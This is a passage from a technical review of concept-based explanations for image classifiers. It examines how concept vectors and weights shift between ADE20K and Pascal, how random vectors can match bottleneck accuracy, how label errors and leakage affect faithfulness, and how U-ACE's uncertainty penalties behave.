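| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

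Eight of the ten scenes have exactly one concept in common, and the hockey arena and the legislative chamber have none.

The researchers suspect that the explanations differ because some concepts appear more often in one dataset than in the other. Dogs are in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images, which could explain why "dog" matters for corn fields only in Pascal. Their other example is weaker because the gap is small. "Chair" matters for the legislative chamber only in ADE20K, but chairs appear in 16.7% of its images and 13.5% of Pascal's. The photographs also differ in ways these percentages don't capture. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

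Some of the disagreement may be noise, since with an L1 penalty the choice among closely correlated concepts is almost arbitrary. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) measures this kind of variation for a different type of explanation by splitting the images into two separate sets and checking whether the most frequent explanations are the same in both. Ramaswamy and colleagues report no such split of ADE20K, so we can't tell from their lists how much of the difference comes from changing the dataset.

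They also compared the labels that Network Dissection gives to neurons, the individual units of a layer. This method finds the image regions where a neuron is most active and picks the concept whose marked regions overlap them best. 123 neurons matched a concept well enough to get a label on both collections. According to the paper's main text, 60 neurons had very different labels on the two collections, but the full list in the appendix has 69. For example, neuron 239 is labeled "pool table" on ADE20K and "horse" on Pascal.

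A neuron could respond to both pool tables and horses. The researchers checked for this and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the threshold for both of their labels. However, the check misses some cases because the two datasets name concepts differently. Nine of the 69 are "bus" neurons in Pascal, and all nine have zero overlap with "bus" in ADE20K, almost certainly because ADE20K uses the label "autobus" instead. The method also penalises rare concepts, because it counts a neuron as active only in the top 0.5% of its responses. In a collection with few buses, most of that 0.5% must be responses to other things.

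### Two vectors for grass

The concept vectors differed most clearly between datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues took 32 fairly common concepts, trained one vector for each on ADE20K and another on Pascal, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair. The mean of the 32 values in their appendix is 0.087. The main text reports the average as 0.078, but that is the median.

For grass, the similarity is 0.04. Two random directions in this network's 512-dimensional embedding space typically have a similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative, so the two grass vectors are no more alike than random ones. Yet both detect grass well in their own collections. Given one picture with grass and one without, the ADE20K vector ranks the one with grass higher 95.1% of the time, and the Pascal vector does so 91.7% of the time.

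Random variation in training is unlikely to explain such low values. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues trained vectors for stripes, zigzags and dots 15 times from the same pool of pictures (*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, 2023). In a ResNet-50, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 to 0.97, depending on the layer, when they first averaged the activations over all positions in the image, and 0.62 to 0.75 when they did not. These are different concepts in a different network, but the values are all far above 0.087.

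More pictures from the same source wouldn't make the two vectors match either. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance due to the random contrast pictures is inversely proportional to their number, so ten times as many pictures leave a tenth of the variance. Each vector approaches a limit as pictures are added, but that limit depends on where the pictures come from, so a larger sample from Pascal only makes the Pascal vector more precise.

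An experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, suggests how two such different vectors can both work. They trained a vector for "horse" on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then trained a second vector, replacing the horse pictures with pictures without horses that the first vector had wrongly classified as horses. Across 148 objects from Broden, the second kind of vector still classified 74% of test pictures correctly, compared with 81% for the first kind and 50% for guessing. The average similarity between the two was 0.62. Annotators may have missed a few real horses in the misclassified pictures, but it seems that much of what a concept vector detects is the concept's usual surroundings. If grass has different surroundings in ADE20K and Pascal, its two vectors can point in different directions and each still work on its own dataset.

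Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how much could be learned about the network from each image collection without being limited to concepts. They discarded the network's last layer and trained a new one to reproduce the network's predictions from the same embeddings. The new layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. The original last layer would match every prediction from those embeddings, so the researchers are wrong to call these figures strict upper bounds on how much of the network an explanation can capture. The figures show instead that the images contain too little information to recover the original layer. Pascal's figure may be lower partly because it has only half as many images. A concept explanation is computed from the same images but uses less information about each one.

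### Concepts that are harder to learn than the scene

An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of "toilet" suggests that the network detects a toilet and uses it to predict "bathroom". This would be odd if toilets were harder for it to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for the concepts on the embeddings of a ResNet-18. They scored each concept and class by how consistently images with it ranked above images without it, adjusting for differences in how common the concepts and classes were. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the bird collection, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

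The same pattern appears within individual explanations. In Interpretable Basis Decomposition's explanations of ten scenes, at least one of the top five concepts was always harder to learn than the scene. Bathroom scored 43.3%, while its concepts ranged from 39.9% for toilet to 9.6% for screen door. Pasture scored 19.2%, more than field (6.8%) and slope (4.1%) but less than leaf (21.1%).

They conclude that an explanation can't be correct unless its concepts are easy to learn. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the classes were learned under much better conditions than the concepts. All the scene network's layers were trained on more than a million photographs, whereas each concept classifier was trained on a frozen embedding, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. For the birds, the species scores come from a network trained on birds, but the attribute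 scores come from one trained on general photographs. When Koh and colleagues trained networks directly on the bird attributes, the error was only about 3%. A network could also respond to porcelain and curved edges without encoding "toilet" in a form that a small linear classifier can recover.

A low score is still a reason to be cautious about the explanation, because it means the activation for "toilet" is noisy, and noise in one concept moves some of its weight to the concepts that accompany it. The probe images determine which concepts those are, and therefore how much weight moves. The learnability problem also affects people, as volunteers in the same study missed many of the concepts in the pictures.

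### How far the scores moved

Piratla and colleagues turned the comparison of ADE20K and Pascal into a single number for each method. They explained 50 scene classes with the same 730 concepts. Because the methods use different scales, they replaced each importance score with the concept's rank divided by the number of concepts, which runs from about 0 for the top concept to 1 for the bottom one. They then averaged the change in this value between the two collections, counting only concepts with nonzero importance:

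| Method | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Lasso on human concept labels | 0.41 |
| TCAV | 0.41 |
| Y-CBM | 0.33 |
| O-CBM | 0.32 |
| U-ACE | 0.19 |

A shift of 0.41 is about 300 places in a list of 730. Between two random rankings, a concept would shift by 0.33 on average, or by about 0.5 if it were at the very top of one of them. The first four methods are therefore not clearly more consistent than chance.

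The fit to human labels changed most, even though Piratla and colleagues treat it as the closest available thing to the truth. One reason is that it can't use a concept that has no labelled examples. If nobody labelled an ice rink in Pascal, that column of the data is all zeros and the lasso gives it no weight. Y-CBM, O-CBM and U-ACE rely on CLIP, which still gives every Pascal picture a score for "ice rink", and these scores vary. The three methods also start from the same embedding of each phrase whichever collection they use, so less changes between their two runs.

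Some of the 0.41 may also come from the way the researchers rank ties, which is to put concepts with equal scores in alphabetical order. A lasso produces many ties because it sets many weights to exactly zero. If almost all 730 weights are zero in Pascal, a concept that ranks first in ADE20K but has no weight in Pascal drops to its alphabetical place, so "airplane" would hardly move and "windowpane" would fall nearly to the bottom. TCAV should have a similar problem, because the researchers applied it just before the network's final linear step, where its score can only be 0 or 1.

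Part of the shift may also be correct. In the earlier example, the weight of lawn goes from +0.3 to −0.3 when the images change, and each value accurately describes its collection. A method that gave lawn the same weight in both collections would be more stable but wrong about at least one of them.

For the same reason, U-ACE's small shift doesn't prove that its explanations are right. Listing the concepts alphabetically for every class would give a shift of zero without describing how the network works. If CLIP gives high scores for "hoof" to any picture of a field, the same error can occur in both collections and make the explanations agree. U-ACE also pushes the importance of rare or poorly recognised concepts towards zero, which reduces the shift whether or not the network uses those concepts.

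The right answer is known for the coloured images that Piratla and colleagues used elsewhere. They trained the network on equal numbers of red, green, blue and white images, so red and green should matter equally for the class they form. When the probe dataset contained no red images, most methods gave "red" the wrong importance, and the same happened with green. Depending on the images used, a reader would wrongly conclude that one colour matters more. U-ACE's error ranges were wide enough that the difference between red and green was not statistically significant, which is better than a confident ranking when the probe dataset has no red images.

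### The same images, fitted differently

Keeping the images fixed doesn't settle the explanation either. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, explained a Places365 network six times using only ADE20K. They represented the concepts in three ways, from yes-or-no human labels, which they consider easiest to understand, through predicted probabilities to raw scores. They also fitted each version to two targets, either the network's full set of class scores or just its final answer. For "bedroom", the concepts with the three largest weights, positive or negative, were:

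| Form of the concepts | Fitted to all class scores | Fitted to the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | bed, building, pillow | cap, buffet, saucepan |
| Probabilities | bulletin board, counter, footbridge | counter, food, refrigerator |
| Raw scores | wardrobe, pitcher, flag | clock, lamp, wardrobe |

Across scene classes, two of these explanations typically shared only one of their top ten concepts. They also shared one when the network sorted scenes into 16 broad groups, and two when it only distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes.

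Whether concepts are represented by human labels or by scores affects which ones are useful to the fit. A human label for "footbridge" is zero on almost every picture, so it carries little information, whereas a score for "footbridge" varies from picture to picture and may reflect other things in the scene. Accordingly, the explanations based on human labels generally used concepts that were more common, larger in the picture and easier to learn. Restricting the signs of the weights also affects which concepts are used. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which allows only positive weights, explained "bedroom" with headboard, pillow and eiderdown, while the closest version without that restriction used grandstand, coffee maker and doorframe.

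Two features of the experiment exaggerate the disagreement. Ranking by weight puts rare concepts such as "saucepan" near the top, even though a large weight on a label that is nearly always zero changes few predictions. The researchers also started from 309 concepts and removed correlated ones separately for each of the three forms, so some explanations could not share a concept because only one of their lists included it. The second problem doesn't affect explanations in the same row of the table, which had the same candidates. With human labels, the two explanations in that row still share no top concept for "bedroom", although they use the same network, images and concept list.

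## Does high accuracy show that the concept weights can be trusted?

High accuracy doesn't show that the concept weights can be trusted, because a bottleneck's accuracy depends on how well its activations predict the class, and the concept names play no part in the calculation. If someone swapped the names "cow" and "fence" in the pasture model, it would classify every photograph as before, but its table would give fence a weight of 2.0 and cow a weight of 0.4. Fitting to the network's own scores doesn't prevent this, because those scores don't depend on the names either.

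In practice, a concept vector may respond to something other than its concept, which is harder to notice than a swapped name. The linear model can adjust its weights to compensate, so its predictions stay accurate even though the weights no longer describe the named concepts.

### Random concept vectors

Schmalwasser and colleagues examined the extreme case, in which the vectors mean nothing at all. The toy network shows how this can work. Suppose the third entry of every embedding is half the first, as in the hillside's (2, 0, 1). Take two arbitrary vectors, (0, 1, 2) and (2, −1, −2), and call them "violin" and "accordion". With the pasture class vector from earlier, (2.8, −0.6, 0.9), the network's pasture score before adding the constant is

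pasture score = 1.325 × violin + 1.925 × accordion

for every possible picture. The hillside has an activation of 2 for each, which gives the correct score of 6.5. The model matches the network perfectly, and its table reports that accordions matter more than violins for recognising a pasture.

Two vectors are enough here because the embeddings have three entries but vary in only two independent ways. The general argument makes three assumptions. The embeddings lie in a flat subspace with *m* dimensions, which may be far fewer than their *d* entries. The network's last layer is linear up to the final conversion into probabilities. There are *K* random vectors, with *K* at least *m*, and any function applied to their activations can be undone. In symbols, an embedding *a* and its activations *c* are

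*a* = *Uz*
*c* = *σ*(*Pa*)

where *z* holds the *m* numbers that really vary, *U* turns them into an embedding, the rows of *P* are the random vectors, and *σ* is the function applied to the activations. The embedding can then be recovered exactly:

*a* = *U*(*PU*)† *σ*⁻¹(*c*)

From right to left, *σ*⁻¹ undoes *σ*, the pseudo-inverse (*PU*)† turns the result back into *z*, and *U* rebuilds the embedding. The pseudo-inverse recovers *z* exactly, because random vectors are almost certain to capture all *m* dimensions. Applying the network's last layer to the recovered embedding then gives the network's original prediction. If the activations are inner products, *σ* changes nothing and these steps combine into one weight matrix, so an ordinary linear classifier can learn it.

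The argument needs only one random vector per dimension in which the embeddings vary, not one per embedding entry. Real embeddings probably lie near a curved surface instead of a flat one. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem for the curved case, which says that enough random vectors approximately preserve the distances between embeddings. The number needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with the logarithm of *d*. Recovering an embedding from a curved surface may take a flexible classifier, but post-hoc bottlenecks usually have a linear one. The proof for linear classifiers therefore covers only the flat case, and experiments are needed to tell whether this limitation matters in practice.

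They ran such an experiment on CIFAR-100 with a CLIP image encoder. They drew random vectors, scaled each to length one, froze them, and used the activations to train a linear classifier with an elastic-net penalty. As they added vectors, accuracy rose towards that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder reconstructed the embeddings with less error. Post-hoc bottlenecks with concepts from Broden, ConceptNet and GPT-3 did only marginally better than random sets of the same size. They found the same pattern for CIFAR-10, the bird collection and a set of computer-drawn shapes.

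The real concept vectors may still be more meaningful than the random ones, but accuracy is a poor way to tell. When a bottleneck with 500 concepts is nearly as accurate as the original network, most of that accuracy may come from having 500 directions, so the useful comparison is with a bottleneck that uses 500 random vectors.

### Testing the concepts without retraining

Schmalwasser and colleagues call concept scores *faithful* if their expected error against the true concepts is as small as possible on the task's own images. Read literally, this definition requires only the best scores the embedding allows, which could still be poor if the network barely encodes the concept. In practice, readers need to know whether the score for "striped" tracks stripes in the images being explained.

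To check this, they used Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each object has a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They trained a small network to identify objects in pictures containing several, froze it, and built bottlenecks on it to sort single-object pictures into 36 classes. Because the correct rule from concepts to classes is known, they could evaluate each bottleneck with two classifiers. They trained one on the activations as usual. The other applied the correct rule, so it could succeed only if the activations matched the concepts they were named after.

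| How the concept vectors were learned | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects of which at least one has it | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, out-of-distribution pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
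| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The out-of-distribution pictures were abstract patterns that shared a concept, such as stripes, but looked nothing like the task's pictures. DINOv3 is another model that can compare images with phrases. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO as its object detector.

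The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case. Using the correct rule instead reduced accuracy to 21% for the out-of-distribution pictures and to 4% for Grounding DINO's labels, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. In those two cases, the trained classifier must have used the activations in ways the concept names don't describe, so it would be a mistake to read its weight for "striped" as the importance of stripes.

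Concept accuracy is a better check than class accuracy, but the table shows that it can also mislead. The second row has a concept accuracy of only 70%, yet the correct rule works almost perfectly. The likely reason is that all the scores for a concept are too high or too low by a similar amount, which puts many on the wrong side of the cut-off but keeps them in the same order. A linear model absorbs such a shift in its constant term, so the weights are unaffected. The last row has a concept accuracy of 85%, but each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so scores that almost always indicate "absent" are right most of the time even though they are useless for telling objects apart.

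Comparing the directions of concept vectors also has limits, because a low similarity is weak evidence that a vector has failed. Vectors learned from randomly corrupted labels detected the concepts with 98% accuracy, although their average cosine similarity to the true vectors was only 0.02. Similarly, the vectors for grass learned from ADE20K and Pascal both detected grass, although they were nearly unrelated.

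### Concepts learned from the wrong pictures

One cause of unfaithful scores is a difference between the pictures used to learn the concept vectors and the task's pictures. Even if "striped" means the same in two collections, the embeddings of their striped pictures may lie in different places. On Elements, vectors learned from abstract patterns recognised concepts with 98% accuracy in new patterns and 77% in the task's pictures. Testing a vector on held-out pictures from its own source would not reveal this problem.

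Schmalwasser and colleagues borrow a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how a model trained on one kind of data performs on another:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept pictures + ½ × divergence + sampling term + *λ*

The *divergence* measures how easily the two collections can be told apart. The paper estimates it by training a classifier to guess which collection an embedding came from. If the classifier's error rate is *ε*, the divergence is about 2(1 − 2*ε*), which is zero when the classifier does no better than chance (*ε* = 0.5). The remaining term, *λ*, is the best single concept detector's combined error on both collections. The paper treats *λ* as negligible because the concept's meaning doesn't change. But *λ* may still be large if no single linear boundary can separate striped from plain pictures in both collections.

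The bound is also loose. If the classifier can always tell the collections apart, half the divergence is 1, and the bound allows any error rate. The estimate is more useful for ranking sources of concept pictures. On Elements, its correlation with the actual change in the concept detectors' error between collections was above 0.9, and an analyst can calculate it without concept labels for the task.

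For birds, the researchers compared the bird collection with Broden and found a correlation above 0.85. However, the design of the test partly produces this result, because they took the positive examples of a concept from one collection and the negative examples from the other. A detector for "beak" could then succeed in training by learning which collection a picture came from, and it would fail on the task precisely when the collections are easy to tell apart.

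### Labels that are consistently wrong

Methods that take labels from CLIP or a detector can use the task's own images, which avoids the shift, but their labels can be wrong. The harm from wrong labels depends more on whether the errors follow a pattern than on how many there are.

Suppose 100 photographs include 10 of boats on water, 30 of water without boats, and 60 with neither. A labeller that marks "boat" wherever it detects water makes 30 mistakes, and a vector trained on its labels is the vector for water. Now suppose someone instead starts with correct labels and flips 30% of them at random. These labels are no more accurate overall than the labeller's, but about 70% of the pictures with boats still have the label "boat", against 30% of the others. A least-squares fit with plenty of data therefore gives a vector with the right direction and 40% of its proper length. A larger weight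 in the linear model then compensates for the short vector.

Schmalwasser and colleagues express the condition for harmless errors as

average of (given label − true label) × embedding entry = 0

for every entry of the embedding. Errors that have nothing to do with the embedding cancel out in training, while errors tied to water textures do not. Strictly speaking, random flips violate the condition, because they can only lower the label of a picture with a boat and raise the label of one without. But since the effect is to shorten the vector without turning it, the concept keeps its meaning. This agrees with the result on Elements, where 25% random errors cost only two percentage points under the correct rule.

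The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated with the embeddings, both on Elements and for the first 50 bird attributes. The researchers suggest choosing a labeller by the average strength of this correlation, which ranks Grounding DINO best (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). Under the correct rule, the order was reversed, with Grounding DINO at 4%, CLIP at 54% and DINOv3 at 78%. The correlation doesn't measure how large the errors are, and calculating it requires the true labels that the analyst was trying to do without.

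Grounding DINO's 4% is probably not typical of its performance on photographs, because it was trained on natural images and rarely detected the concepts in geometric shapes on a white background. The experiment shows that accuracy can be perfect even when the concepts fail completely, but it doesn't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

A consistent labelling error assigns one concept's importance to another concept's name. If "boat" actually measures water, its weight is the weight of water. If the list also includes "water", the two behave like synonyms.

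### Information that the names don't cover

Even a score that tracks its concept can contain information about the class beyond what the concept itself provides. This extra information is called *leakage*. For example, a grass score of 0.93 might be typical of pasture images and 0.88 typical of golf course images, although both contain grass.

*Soft* bottlenecks pass on a continuous score or probability for each concept, while *hard* ones pass on only whether the concept is present. Park (2026) points out in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that label-free models use continuous activations throughout. The original post-hoc method also uses continuous scores. Its concept vectors are fixed before the classifier is trained, so training can't adjust them to carry more information about the class. But the random vectors show that continuous scores can carry that information anyway.

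*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* distinguishes leakage about the class from leakage about other concepts. Leakage about other concepts matters for the weights because it adds correlation that isn't in the images. If the grass score partly reflects cows, the grass and cow scores will be correlated even in a dataset where cows and grass appear independently, which makes it harder to separate their effects when fitting the weights.

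Measures of leakage use *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *CBM-Bench* uses a score from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), which for concept *i* is

leakageᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

Here *ĉ*ᵢ is the predicted concept, *c*ᵢ the true one, *y* the class, *I* the mutual information and *H*(*y*) the total uncertainty about the class. Suppose half the pictures show pastures, and grass appears in 80% of the pasture pictures and 20% of the others. Knowing whether there is grass removes 28% of the uncertainty about the class. If the grass score lets someone identify pastures with 95% accuracy, with errors equally common for pastures and other pictures, it removes 71%. The leakage is the difference, about 0.44.

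The score measures each concept separately and then averages, so it can miss information that only a combination of activations carries. A single random vector may carry little information about the class even when several hundred together determine it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) instead estimates *I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*), the information about the class in all the predicted concepts once all the true ones are known. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a more practical test. It trains one linear classifier on true concept labels and another on predicted ones, starting with the concepts least related to the class. If the second classifier can identify the class from irrelevant concepts, their predictions are leaking class information.

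*CBM-Bench* tested six models with concepts built in during training, three hard and three soft, on birds and on two collections with labelled object parts. The hard models had almost no leakage and the soft ones consistently had more, especially on the object parts. The accuracies show how much the extra information can matter:

| Collection | Hard models | Soft models | Network without a bottleneck |
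|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts for 200 classes | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part, 89 concepts for 20 classes | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet, 40 concepts for 158 classes | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

On PartImageNet, a classifier given the true concept labels reached only about 12% accuracy, which is unsurprising because two species of fish both have a head, a body, fins and a tail. The soft models scored at least 71% with the same 40 concepts, so most of their accuracy must come from something other than which parts are present. Some of it could come from legitimate visual detail, such as how clearly a fin is visible, but a table of weights for "fish fin" and "fish tail" doesn't show this.

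One soft model, MCBM, had the highest class accuracy on both birds (74%) and Pascal-Part (83%) but the lowest concept accuracy (72% and 77%). Every other model's concept accuracy was at least 95%.

Soft scores improve accuracy less when the concept list already describes the classes well. The hard and soft models were about equally accurate on birds. When Park trained both kinds on CIFAR-100 with 892 concepts, the soft model reached 39.3% and the hard one 38.0%. A large accuracy gap between soft and hard versions of the same model is a sign that the concept list is too short or too coarse, although the gap can also arise because hard models can be difficult to train.

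Leakage and unfaithful scores are separate problems, and a test for one can miss the other, so low leakage doesn't prove that the weights are sound. In *Measuring What Matters*, one design scored 0.0017 for leakage, against 0.05 to 0.11 for three others, because it predicts the class directly from the image instead of from its concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues applied two leakage measures to their bottlenecks for Elements. One measure was higher for the vectors learned from the task's own pictures (0.56) than for those learned from abstract patterns (0.41), although only the first set was faithful. The other measure was nearly the same for both sets.

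### Right concepts for the wrong reasons

A model can also predict a concept correctly from something that appears alongside it. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) show a model that correctly predicts a lamp's shade and a cat's leg, but relies most on the lamp's stem for the shade and on the background for the leg.

*CBM-Bench* measured how much of the evidence for a concept falls inside the region that annotators marked. With a common heatmap method, the share was about 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part, even though concept accuracy was mostly above 95%. High concept accuracy is easy to reach on PartImageNet. For example, a picture of a fish contains at most four of the 40 parts, so marking every part absent would be right at least 90% of the time. The low shares are partly due to small parts and coarse heatmaps, and another heatmap method raised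 the share for birds from 26–40% to 53–68%.

A second test avoids heatmaps by using pictures of birds edited to replace one attribute with another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases. They seem to have learned which attributes occur together in a species, which works well on ordinary photographs, where black crowns usually come with black throats. If so, the weight for "black crown" may reflect the appearance of the whole bird.

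These models learned from human concept labels, so the figures don't apply directly to post-hoc methods. But post-hoc methods have no obvious advantage here, because CLIP's scores and most concept vectors also describe whole images without specifying where the concept should be.

### Different lists with equal accuracy

Any two concept lists whose vectors span the same directions can produce exactly the same predictions with a linear classifier, even if they have no concepts in common. For the pasture network, one list might be grass, cow and fence, and the other sheep, barn and sky. If both span all the directions in which the embeddings vary, both can match the network perfectly, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either table of weights.

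Accuracy can still expose a list that is clearly inadequate. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Concepts in Motion*, developed MoTIF, a bottleneck model for classifying videos. It compares short stretches of video with a list of phrases and tracks each phrase's score over time. On a collection of everyday actions with objects, they tried several kinds of list:

| Concept list | Number of concepts | Accuracy |
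|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 60 | 18.0% |
| Phrases such as "lift the box" | 104 | 22.1% |
| Verbs | 135 | 24.4% |
| All of these and more | 391 | 29.8% |

The paper attributes the advantage of verbs over nouns to the importance of actions in these videos. That is plausible, but accuracy also rises with the length of the concept list in every row, as it would with random vectors. Comparing 60 nouns with 60 verbs would distinguish the two explanations.

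A concept list can also gain accuracy by including concepts that nearly repeat the class names. Knab and colleagues checked explanations on a dataset of 51 human actions and found that the top concept closely resembled the name of the predicted class in 47% of cases with one image encoder and 59% with another. An explanation that attributes the prediction "jump" mainly to the concept "jump" may be correct, but it reveals little about how the model recognises jumping.

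In their most relevant test, Knab and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same prompt five times, asking for more than 100 concepts suited to a collection of breakfast-making videos. They did the same for their other collections. The breakfast lists differ in length (one has 223 concepts, another 128) and in style. One consists of single words such as "butter" and "toast", while three others include "butter toast" as a single concept. One list even includes "family sitting" and "morning light". Accuracy changed only moderately from list to list, which they take as evidence that their model is robust.

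High accuracy is evidence that the model's predictions are robust. The test compared accuracy but not importance scores, so it does not show whether "butter toast" had a similar weight in the three lists that include it.

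## Does accounting for uncertain concept scores make the weights steadier?

Accounting for uncertainty makes the weights steadier when some of the listed concepts are hard to measure, because the fit then gives those concepts little weight. It helps much less when concepts are easy to measure but overlap, and it can hide a concept that the network relies on. The main method of this kind for explaining an existing network is U-ACE (Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations), which Piratla and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2023. They attribute the instability of earlier methods to unmodelled noise, and describe their own explanations as stable to the choice of concepts.

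### Attaching an error to each activation

Like the label-free method, U-ACE takes each phrase on the list and finds the direction in the network's embedding space whose activations best match CLIP's scores for the phrase. The cosine similarity between the activations and CLIP's scores, cos *α*, measures how well they match. If some direction reproduces CLIP's scores for "grass" exactly, cos *α* is 1 and the angle *α* is zero. If no direction matches them even roughly, *α* is close to 90°.

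CLIP's own score for a picture is the cosine of another angle, *θ*, between its embeddings of the picture and the phrase. For each picture and concept, U-ACE computes

mean activation = cos *θ* × cos *α*
error = sin *θ* × sin *α*

The picture lies at an angle *θ* from CLIP's vector for "grass", and the network's counterpart of that vector lies at an angle *α* from CLIP's vector. The angle between the picture and the counterpart is therefore between *θ* − *α* and *θ* + *α*. The cosines of these limits are the mean activation plus and minus the error. With a CLIP score of cos *θ* = 0.3 and a good match (cos *α* = 0.95), the activation is 0.29 ± 0.30. With a poor match (cos *α* = 0.6), it is 0.18 ± 0.76.

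These errors are worst cases, because an activation reaches the end of its range only if all three directions lie in one plane. In 512 dimensions, random directions would typically give an error of about 0.01 in the first case instead of 0.30. Overstating the errors does little harm, because U-ACE later rescales them all by a common factor and only their relative sizes matter.

In the formula, cos *α* is the same for every picture, so the mean activation is CLIP's score multiplied by a constant and does not depend on the network's own embedding of the picture. The network affects the explanation only through its logits and one number per concept. So although U-ACE begins with the same search for directions as O-CBM, it is closer to Y-CBM, which fits the logits using CLIP's scores.

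That number can also be misleading. In their proof, Piratla and colleagues compare the two lists of scores without subtracting the averages. If CLIP's scores for "giraffe" average 0.20 and typically vary by 0.02, a direction that gives every picture the same activation has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with those scores, even though it carries no information about giraffes. Subtracting each list's average first, as the label-free method does, would avoid this. The match also needs to be checked on new pictures, because when there are fewer pictures than embedding entries, some direction will usually match any list of scores perfectly.

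### A separate penalty for each concept

U-ACE then averages each concept's errors over the probe pictures to get one typical error, *ε*ₖ. Before fitting the network's logits, it gives each weight a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values. This prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance *λ*/*ε*ₖ², so doubling the error halves the standard deviation. A weight multiplies the error in an activation as well as the activation itself, and this prior gives the product of weight and typical error the same spread for every concept.

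The logits *y* then update the prior. Let *C* contain the mean activations, with one row per concept and one column per picture, and let 1/*β* be the variance of whatever the concepts can't explain. The updated distribution, called the *posterior*, is again normal, with covariance Σ and mean *μ*:

Σ⁻¹ = *β* *CC*ᵀ + diag(*ε*²) / *λ*
*μ* = *β* Σ *Cy*

The entries of *μ* are the importance scores, and the diagonal of Σ gives their variances. The same scores minimise

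sum of squared errors + (*ε*₁²*w*₁² + *ε*₂²*w*₂² + …) / (*λβ*)

Ridge regression, which is least squares with an ordinary L2 penalty, is the special case in which all the errors are equal.

U-ACE chooses *λ* and *β* by adding random errors to the activations, within their computed ranges, and finding the *λ* and *β* that still predict the logits best. Independent errors between −*s* and *s* raise the expected squared error on a picture by *w*²*s*²/3 for each concept of weight *w*, so fitting to noisy activations favours small weights even without an explicit penalty.

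In the last step, U-ACE sets every weight below a threshold to zero, choosing the threshold so that accuracy on the training pictures falls by no more than a preset amount. Adding a concept to the list can change this threshold and therefore which of the other concepts appear in the explanation.

Suppose an analyst fits the pasture logit with two concepts, grass and hoof, whose standardised activations have a correlation of 0.8. The error for hoof is seven times the error for grass, so the penalty on its squared weight is 49 times as large, say 0.98 per picture against 0.02. For comparison, ridge regression applies the average, 0.5, to both. Part of the logit depends on neither concept, and there are enough pictures to ignore sampling noise. These are the weights for grass and hoof, in that order, for three different networks:

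| Least squares | Ridge regression | U-ACE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.53 and 0.25 | 0.97 and 0.01 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.39 and 0.39 | 0.77 and 0.14 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.53 | 0.57 and 0.28 |

The first network is the case U-ACE is designed for. Ridge regression gives hoof substantial weight only because hooves appear with grass, and U-ACE gives it almost none. In the second network, the two concepts contribute equally, but U-ACE gives them very unequal weights. The third network responds only to hoof, yet U-ACE gives grass twice the weight of hoof, while ridge regression correctly gives hoof more weight than grass.

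U-ACE's reported error ranges don't show this. A strong penalty holds a weight near zero and narrows the range around it, so in this example the range for hoof is 28% narrower than the range for grass. The ranges are more useful when a concept is easy to measure but missing from the pictures, as in the test without red images, because its prior is then wide and the pictures do little to narrow it.

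### How much the proofs owe to the errors

Piratla and colleagues prove that U-ACE gives a single relevant concept a weight of 1 and all irrelevant concepts a weight of 0, however many there are. By their approximation, a concept with the true vector *u* and an error of *σ* gets the weight

(*u* · *w*) / (‖*u*‖² + penalty × *σ*²)

where *w* is the direction the network uses. For an irrelevant concept, *u* · *w* is zero, so the weight is zero even without a penalty. The proof uses the true concept vectors for U-ACE and noisy estimates of them for ordinary regression, and this difference accounts for the whole advantage. Ordinary regression with the true vectors would also give the irrelevant concepts zero.

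Their other proof concerns two nearly identical concepts, for which least squares gave weights of 19 and −18. Here the penalty does help. Working through the example shows that a penalty of 0.02 on each squared weight reduces them to 1.3 and −1.2, and a penalty of 0.2 reduces them to 0.17 and −0.09. But the two concepts have the same error, so U-ACE is identical to ridge regression here, and an analyst could avoid the large weights without estimating any errors.

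### Tests on photographs

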